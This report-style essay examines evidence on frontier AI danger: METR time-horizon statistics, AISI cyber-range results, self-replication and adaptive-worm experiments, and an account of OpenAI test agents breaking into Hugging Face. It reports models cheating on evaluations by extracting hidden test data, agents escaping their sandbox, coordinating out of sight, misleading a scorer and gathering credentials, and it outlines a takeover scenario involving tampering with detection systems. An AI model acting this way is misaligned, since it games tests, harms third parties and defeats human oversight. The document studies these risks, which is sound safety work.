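METR publishes an 80% horizon as well as a 50% one. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes the difference as one between reliability and capability, although METR reads both figures off the same curve. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists both horizons for GPT-5 and o3, measured on the original tasks. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are the ones METR first published in February 2026, before the correction.

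| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 14 |

The model that had a 50% chance of completing two days' work was reliable, even by this modest standard, only on tasks of about an hour. The gap may be larger in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

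The ratio in the last column depends only on *β*. A ratio of 5.5 corresponds to a *β* of about 0.57 and a ratio of 14 to about 0.37, so on these figures Opus 4.6's success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. Newer models may be able to finish some very long projects while still failing some tasks of an hour or two, or the difference may be noise. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed an earlier finding, from work done for METR, that one *β* shared by all the models predicts results on new tasks better than a separate *β* for each. If every model has the same *β*, the ratio should be the same for all of them, and at least one of the two figures for Opus 4.6 is wrong.

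Which horizon matters depends on the harm, because different harms require different levels of reliability. Even 80% is far too low for agents that have to stay hidden for months. Requiring higher reliability can shorten the horizon greatly. Extending the curve implied by GPT-5's two figures to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about 30 seconds. This is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

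### Too few long tasks

To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails, and it has very few for the strongest models. Of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and only five take 16 hours or more. With five tasks, one different result changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

The shortage of long tasks widens the confidence intervals for more capable models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the top of the interval is about three times the bottom, but for Opus 4.6 it is more than 12 times. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But models improved so quickly that by the end of February METR was calling the larger set nearly saturated.

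Changing the tasks can move the estimates even when the models stay the same. When METR switched from the original tasks to TH1.1, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones. The GPT-5 estimate less than doubled, but those two sets shared most of their tasks. TH2 adds tasks far longer than any in TH1.1, so the exact gap between Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, which were measured on different sets, is unreliable.

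The scaffold also affects the measured horizon. When METR ran its original tasks with two different sets of testing software, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with the older software and 78 with the newer. GPT-4o also did better with the older software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with the newer software, at 164 minutes compared with 122, although METR could not rule out chance in that case. Someone who builds a better scaffold for a particular job may get more out of a model than METR did.

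### Human times that nobody measured

The scale measures a task by how long it takes a person, but for most of the longest tasks that time is an estimate. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Hiring several experts to spend days on the same problem is expensive, and some of them will fail or give up. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR relied on an expert's estimate for 29% of all 228 tasks. These are concentrated among the long tasks, which determine where today's best models fall on the scale. TH2 doesn't solve this problem, since most of its human times are estimates too.

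*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates how much this uncertainty matters. METR's calculation treats each human time as exact. Allowing for random error in the times widens the intervals by only 14%, because errors on different tasks partly cancel. Errors that all go in the same direction matter more. If every human time were off by as much as one expert typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 hours to about 28, a bit more than one doubling either way.

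METR's task times are probably biased, but the known biases push in opposite directions. METR counts only the people who succeeded. Those who gave up would presumably have needed longer, so the tasks are harder than the recorded times suggest, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures raises time horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its experts lacked the background knowledge that professionals have in their daily work. This counts as an error if we want to compare an agent with an experienced employee, but not if we want to compare it with a skilled outsider.

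ErnestScribbler also found that these errors affect the growth rate much less than the level of the horizon. Multiplying every human time by the same number changes every model's horizon by the same factor, so the number of doublings between models stays the same. But the level does matter for estimating how far a model is from a dangerous operation. Suppose the operation would take a human expert three months. The number of doublings the model still needs depends on whether its measured one-week horizon is really one week or three days.

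### When the agent cheats

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced the most confusing result so far. METR (2026) tested the model in June and caught it cheating more often than any other public model tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method to improve a score. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

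METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, only because METR marked the runs differently. Excluding the runs that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so the resulting interval runs from under two working days to more than five working years. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

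The 11-hour figure is probably too low. METR's usual method gives a model no credit for a task on which it cheated, even though the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. The figure of more than 270 hours is far outside the range that the tasks can measure, and finding an answer key is not evidence that a model could do weeks of work. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to assess one model, but the result can't be used to test the trend, because METR used the trend to interpret it.

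Cheating is also partly evidence of the ability we are worried about. An agent that gets at files its testers meant to hide has done some minor hacking, and a real attacker has no rules to follow. But METR's test software is much easier to break into than a well-defended network, so these runs are better evidence of how readily the model breaks rules than of how well it could attack such a network. METR noted that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

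### Whether each doubling is equally hard

The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's data on all 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* *f*(log₂(*t*)).

The function *f* converts human time into difficulty for an AI. It can't fall as human time rises, but it can be steep in some places and flat in others. It is the same for every model. A fuller version also gives each task its own difficulty, because two tasks that take people an hour may not be equally hard for an AI. To check that the extra flexibility wasn't just fitting noise, the researchers divided the tasks into five groups, fitted the curve on four and predicted the results on the fifth. The new curves did better than the straight line on all 12 measures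 of accuracy, though the differences for individual models were mostly too small to be sure of.

Among tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for an AI than shorter ones. Outside that range, difficulty rises with length in nearly the straight line that METR assumed. So a model needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold rise.

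The flat stretch mostly affects models from the time of GPT-4, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new methods give nearly the same success curves, so the re-analysis leaves the horizons of recent models largely unchanged. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a capability score for each model without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart is therefore a good record of the models' relative capabilities, even where the minutes on its axis are misleading.

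The straight line may not continue beyond 30 hours, where TH1.1 has no tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why it should. Very long tasks might mostly involve more of the same kind of work as shorter ones, so a model that can do a week of work could soon do a month. Or they might require something that shorter tasks never test, such as keeping a plan consistent over many weeks, and each further doubling would then be harder than the last. The agents in the argument would have to work in this range to run a long campaign, so a count of doublings based on shorter tasks could be too high or too low.

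## Testing agents on break-ins and self-copying

METR's time horizon measures danger only indirectly, because most of its tasks are ordinary technical work. Some researchers instead give agents harmful tasks in a closed environment and record whether the agents finish them. In the most informative of these tests, an agent has to break into a company's network, or copy an AI model onto another computer and run it there. An agent that could do both outside a test would have much of what it needs for a rogue deployment.

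### What a cyber range tests

A cyber range is a simulated computer network where testers let an agent attempt a whole attack. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) build ranges as chains of machines, services and weaknesses, where each step makes the next one possible. The agent has to plan, keep track of what it has found and recover when something fails, without human help. It succeeds only if it reaches the end, so an agent that completes 31 of 32 steps has failed.

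One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI left a route through it for agents to find. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the first version of that model finished in three attempts out of ten and a later version in six. If the steps were independent, a 30% chance of completing all 32 would imply about 96.3% reliability per step, and a 60% chance about 98.4%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would then double the success rate. But with only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could easily be luck.

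OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. So if one developer held back a model, the ability would still become available elsewhere before long.

### A hardened network with no planted route

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices, and AISI did not plant a route through it, so an agent had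 to find unintended weaknesses to get through.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) gives results for three OpenAI models. The table uses the times and costs Constantin reports.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

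A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news reports compared that time with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, and that the useful comparison would be with human attackers.

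Both Astra models cost roughly $10 or $11 an hour to run, so the newer one is cheaper per run because it is faster. At $168 a run, $1 million would pay for about 6,000 attempts. A criminal group, or an agent with access to a modest amount of money, could afford to run the model.

AISI also found that the Astra models did original security research. They formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen an agent do in its ranges before. An agent that can find new weaknesses remains dangerous even after defenders fix the known ones. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected agents to take much longer to beat the range.

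GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are strong evidence that it can reliably beat this network. A model with a true success rate below 78% would succeed in all 12 runs less than one time in 20. But all 23 successful runs by the two models were against the same network. If AISI overlooked one serious weakness, every run may have benefited from it, and we would learn little about how many other hardened networks the models could get through.

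GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra always did, but the difference in ability between them may be much smaller than those results suggest. AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more text to work with or different instructions. The two models were also much closer on separate, shorter challenges by the security company Irregular. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. That gap could still decide the result of a long attack, because an agent that gets each step right 85% of the time would complete 32 independent steps about once in 180 attempts.

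### The conditions of the test

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't apply to public use. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than AISI's version had. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick a model into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also offers a more permissive version, which it still monitors, to a smaller group of approved security specialists.

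A setup mistake gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no logins, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The runs are therefore good evidence that the agents can move through a protected network, but weaker evidence that they can break into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

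Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders and responding, so the test doesn't show whether the agents could have avoided detection or kept their access. Irregular's results give some reason to doubt that they could. GPT-6 Astra was better at breaking in than GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored practically the same on evasion challenges (52% versus 51%). METR found a similar weakness at stealth when it assessed the companies' internal agents in early 2026. An agent that can break in but struggles to hide is much better suited to a fast attack than to a robust deployment.

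Other differences from a real company made the test easier in some ways and harder in others. The simulated network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, so the agents had less to search but also fewer ways in. The internet connection was off throughout. AISI considers the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing one range doesn't show the most a model can do. That fairly describes the models' skill, but a test without defenders can still overstate their chance of success against active defenders.

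### What the result means for OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, one level below Critical. In its system card of 17 November, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cyberattack, going further than its August announcement about Astra.

AISI concluded that its results support the rating. A model can reach the Critical level in two ways, and the results bear most directly on one of them, carrying out a novel attack on hardened targets from a general goal. The models received a broad goal, found their own way through a network with serious protections and did new research to get there. The other way is to attack unknown flaws in many critical systems. The results are much weaker evidence that the models could do this, because Zero Energy was one simulated company.

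Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra is more cautious. Irregular found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, and that offensive use could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Part of the disagreement may be over the word "hardened", since specialists differ on whether it covers a network with good controls but nobody monitoring it and an attacker already partly inside.

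The rating still seems reasonable. OpenAI had little commercial reason to exaggerate the danger of a product it was about to sell under tighter restrictions, and a government tester's results are consistent with the rating. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh wrote that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations. But the rating covers skill at attack, and to do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, an agent would also have to choose targets whose failure matters that much, reach many of them and do lasting harm before people repaired them. Nobody has tested this whole sequence on a cyber range.

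### An agent that copies a model to another machine

Breaking in gives an agent access to a computer. To keep running there without its owners, the agent also needs a working copy of a model on hardware it controls. It has to move the model's parameters and the scaffold to the new machine, start the model and check that it responds. To spread further, the copy must be able to do the same to another machine.

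In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could break into a machine and then copy itself onto it. They counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered requests. Earlier researchers had usually studied hacking and copying separately. In one experiment that Air and colleagues cite, by Pan and colleagues, an open-weight model copied itself in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it direct access to the target machine.

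They tested four open-weight Qwen models, which copied themselves, and six commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The commercial models could not copy themselves because their parameters were on the companies' servers, so they copied the largest Qwen model instead. The rates below leave out runs in which the agent refused the task.

| Agent | Model it tried to copy | Successful runs | Success rate |
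|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% |
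| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% |

The numbers before the "B" are billions of parameters. The newer model with 27 billion did better than the older one with more than four times as many, so size is a poor guide to this ability.

Refusals strongly affect some of these figures. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and Qwen3.5-122B in 77 of 124. If refusals counted as failures, their success rates would be about 15% and 7%. Those lower rates are closer to what an ordinary user of a commercial model would get, but the rates that exclude refusals are more relevant for an open-weight model, because a determined user can train the refusals away.

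The researchers told the agent to break in and make a copy, and gave it the target's address. Each target had one deliberately simple vulnerability, no defensive layers, and login details stored where real applications rarely keep them. It also had a suitable AI chip and enough disk space. The agent still had to find the vulnerability, work out how to exploit it, and choose how to transfer and start the model.

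Because the targets were so weak, the experiment is much better evidence about copying than about hacking. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of its runs but produced a working copy in only 19%. Claude Opus 4.6 gained control in 97% and finished the copy in 81%. Air and colleagues attribute most of the failures after gaining control to transfers that timed out or agents that ran out of room for text, rather than to limits in the model's ability. A better scaffold might fix both problems, so the same models could probably copy themselves more often than these rates suggest.

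### Copies that make more copies

Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make further copies. They saved the state of a machine after a successful run and had the new copy attack a different target. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs at the second stage and 6% at the third. If each copy gets only one try, multiplying the rates for all three stages gives about a one in a thousand chance that a single start produces a chain of three copies.

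An agent outside a laboratory could try more than once. The number of copies would grow if each copy made more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removed it. To do that, each would have to attack about 17 suitable machines at a 6% success rate, or two at Claude Opus 4.6's 81%. These figures assume that the machines are as weak as the ones in the experiment and that one failure doesn't make the next more likely.

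In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to one in Finland, and the next copy spread to one in India. Each target had a different vulnerability, nobody intervened, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped it there, although the last copy was working and could have gone on. A single demonstration gives no success rate, but it shows that the chain did not depend on the researchers' saved machines.

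Copying speed matters because companies are slow to detect intrusions. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of ten days. A population that doubled every hour would pass a million in 20 hours, but in practice it would run out of suitable machines long before that. The number of suitable machines therefore matters more than the speed of copying.

### A worm that adapts to each machine

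A computer worm is a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop it by repairing the flaws it uses. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm containing an agent that examined each machine and worked out a new attack. The agent used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single AI chip.

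Guan and colleagues released the worm on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without human intervention. On average the worm gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, about 62% of the network. Chains of copies averaged five generations and reached seven at most. The researchers describe 23.1 machines as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 is 70% of 33. Their percentage matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of vulnerabilities the worm correctly identified.

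The tests measured different things, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the lower rates of the Qwen models in the earlier experiment. The worm had a week to revise its approach when an attack failed, while Air and colleagues counted individual runs. The worm's researchers also put in more human work, building an elaborate scaffold that divided the task into phases, stored discoveries and supplied security knowledge that the small model lacked. They gave every machine on the network a common, real-world vulnerability. A small model without that scaffold would probably do much worse, as earlier tests had found.

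The worm exploited three vulnerabilities that became public in 2026, after the model's training ended, by reading published warnings about them. This ability makes patches less effective. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 caused global disruption even though a patch for the flaw they exploited had been available for months. An adaptive worm could start using a new flaw within days of its announcement, when far fewer organisations would have installed a patch.

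To reduce the risk of helping criminals, Guan and colleagues gave the worm no means of hiding and did not tell it to cover its tracks. Their results therefore provide no evidence that such a worm could survive a serious investigation. Together the two experiments show that an agent can spread without human direction once somebody has set it up and started it, but not that an agent would decide to spread. Air and colleagues report that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests by late 2025, even as the measured ability rose from 5% to 60% in two years.

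### Why a frontier model is harder to copy

An agent that runs on an open-weight model can obtain its own parameters without stealing them. A frontier model's parameters are usually kept on its developer's secured servers. An agent that uses such a model over the internet only sends and receives text, so it would have to break into those servers and steal the parameters before it could copy itself.

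The agent would then need somewhere to run the stolen model. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two high-end AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. The smaller Qwen3.6 models run on one older chip at $1 to $2 an hour, and also fit on the best consumer graphics cards. A hypothetical model ten times the size of Qwen3.5-122B would fill 15 of the 80-gigabyte chips and need more memory to run. The chips would also need fast connections between them. Moving the larger model over the same network as Qwen3.5-122B would take ten times as long.

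Even the small models need suitable AI chips, which only a small fraction of servers reachable from the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to self-copying in the real world is probably finding servers with these chips that are also easy to break into, but they did not test this. The worm partly avoided this obstacle because infected machines without such a chip could rely on an infected machine that had one. But a worm of this kind still needs some machines with chips. Each chip can serve only so many copies at a useful speed, and defenders who found the few machines with chips could disable many copies at once.

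For now, the agents best at breaking in have the most trouble copying themselves, while those that can easily copy themselves are weaker. This obstacle is not permanent. A frontier agent could leave behind copies of a smaller model, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 29 runs. Open-weight models are also improving, though they lag behind the frontier. The obstacle hardly applies to an agent already working inside an AI company.

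### Harm that needs physical work

All of these experiments test computer crime. Cooling Tower, an AISI range, comes closest to testing physical harm. It simulates an industrial control system, the kind that operates equipment in factories and power plants. The later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. This is evidence that an agent can figure out how to navigate such a system. Whether it could damage real equipment would also depend on the site's physical safety devices and staff, which a simulated network doesn't include.

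Computer attacks can do great harm without any physical work. WannaCry disrupted Britain's National Health Service, and NotPetya caused more than $10 billion of damage. But it would take roughly 20 attacks the size of NotPetya to cause $200 billion of damage, which is near the bottom of OpenAI's range for severe harm. An AI worm might do more damage because it could adapt, but we can't estimate how much more from a successful test on 33 machines with known weaknesses.

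The evidence is thinnest for disasters that need materials, laboratories or machinery. An agent trying to make a weapon would have to hire, deceive or threaten people, or control robots, and then deal with mistakes it couldn't see directly. A model's skill on a cyber range is very weak evidence of whether it could do that.

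## What agents have already done outside their tests

A cyber range leaves out the staff, customers and bystanders of a real company. Since April 2026, agents have got into the systems of several real companies, each time during a test that went wrong. These incidents provide some of the evidence the ranges lack, but they are harder to interpret because nobody controlled the conditions and the organisations that ran the tests wrote most of the accounts.

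It helps to ask the same questions about each incident. Who set the goal? What did the agents do without being asked, and for how long? What damage followed? Did the agents stop by themselves, did a defender stop them, or did the tests end? How much depended on a mistake in the setup, such as an internet connection that should have been off? The duration and the damage are evidence of what agents can do, while their unprompted actions are evidence of what they tend to do. Fixing a setup mistake may prevent a repeat, but it doesn't make the agents less capable.

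### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a known vulnerability in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The test includes 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among the 198 unsolved ones.

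OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, and gave some enough budget to run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The internal model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Both models ran without the filters and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on this test.

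The best account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Agents left their test environment and tried to mislead the program they believed would score them.

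Nobody had told the agents to work together. One agent posted a request for help with an impossible task, and within hours more than 50 agents were using the board. They shared discoveries and assigned one another work. One agent passed its notes to a newcomer with a much larger budget, which then became a leading coordinator. Others ran experiments to help the group, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own scores. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of the same ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. METR's time horizon measures one agent at a time, so it would not capture what a group can do.

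The cooperation was also clumsy. Agents duplicated work and got in one another's way, and when the investigators' evidence ended, they had not found the general method of cheating they wanted. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to join, and one called the others' actions "clearly unethical". But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined in. One agent decided that it should not harm a real company's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

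### Ten weeks of warnings

The agents' misbehaviour began two months before the attack. The table follows OpenAI's timeline.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another during training and got onto the internet | A team at OpenAI noticed some of this late in the month |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to an internal server | Staff investigated an alert, traced it to the test and advised that the test could continue |
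| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI found the break-in, made repairs and restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | – |
| 10 July | Found working Hugging Face logins that somebody had exposed online | – |
| 11–12 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | – |
| 13 July | Lost their access | Hugging Face shut them out |
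| 16 July | – | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI investigated an alert and connected its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | – | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face reported about 17,600 actions by the agents, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The agents ran commands on 41 production machines, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access in several clusters, or groups of connected machines. They also broke into someone's application on the cloud service Modal. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

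This was unauthorised harm on a large scale, but the damage fell far short of the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The access the agents gained is more worrying than what they did with it, because an attacker who wanted to cause damage could have used the same access to delete or alter files.

Hugging Face was only partly responsible for ending the attack. It shut the agents out about two days after they entered its production systems, well within the ten-day median detection time that Air and colleagues cite for intrusions. But many of the agents had already stopped. A large fraction of them went silent at the same moment, at about 01:30 on 12 July, and all 11 of the most important coordinators had stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended these runs, but don't know what it was. We can't tell how far the attack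 would have gone if those agents had kept running.

OpenAI did much worse as a defender. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had exposed any of OpenAI's data. It did not learn that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after they had entered Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI tuned its methods with hindsight, and in June its staff saw a real alert about the same kind of behaviour and let the test continue.

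### What the outside investigators could check

METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI other than about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI chose the period to examine, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in at OpenAI. The investigation also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

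The amount of material was a bigger problem. Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that these agents deliberately deceived them. The investigators also couldn't run the internal model themselves, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

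The number of agents and the order of events are fairly certain, because the investigators could check them against the message board and Hugging Face's records. The explanations of why agents acted as they did are less certain, because they depend on excerpts that GPT-5.6 Sol selected. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact prompt OpenAI gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues say the instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended vulnerability.

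### Agents that wanted to pass a test

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, though early reports described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce an answer to any of the tasks, but they believed the scorer would reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They were wrong, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer. According to OpenAI, the whole effort did not improve their scores.

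OpenAI gave the agents the goal of passing the test, and the agents chose how to pursue it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

This is partly reassuring, because agents that pursue a good score have no reason to carry on after the test, destroy anything or hide from people for months. When Hugging Face shut them out, some of those still running did very little. One assumed that the service was overloaded and waited, and another reported to the board that its login no longer worked. Developers can also address this kind of motive by removing impossible tasks from their tests and rewarding agents that report a task as broken. OpenAI says it is now training its models to report broken tasks.

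But the same facts show that agents don't need a hostile goal to attack a real company. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that an AI "only doing what it was told" is how misalignment was always going to work. It gives the example of a thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips. The attack also gives some support to Krakovna's argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected logins and access because these might be useful to the group later.

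Grace's objection, that useful systems need not pursue their goals so single-mindedly, still has some merit. OpenAI had trained this model to be unusually persistent, and a less persistent one might have given up. But customers want agents that keep going when a job is difficult, so companies have a commercial reason to train for the trait that contributed to the attack.

### Whether the attack was halfway to a takeover

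A few days after the report came out, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave a much more alarming assessment in a personal capacity. Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating companies had reported six months earlier, this incident felt more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover. The earlier cases typically involved one agent editing a test or opening an answer file, while this one involved more than a thousand agents on projects that outlasted any single agent.

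In Cotra's takeover scenario, agents set up a hidden deployment on an AI company's computers and tamper with the systems meant to detect it. They bring in newer and more capable models as the company builds them. The company hands over more of its work, including AI research, until the agents effectively control it. By then, governments and armies may depend on the same AI systems. Cotra expected frontier agents to be capable of the hidden deployment within about six months, or by around the end of February 2027.

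Cotra put a date only on the first step, but some readers misread the claim as a forecast of a takeover in six months and objected that agents would not have robot armies or new weapons by then. The later steps depend heavily on how much work people choose to hand over, and people could hand over less.

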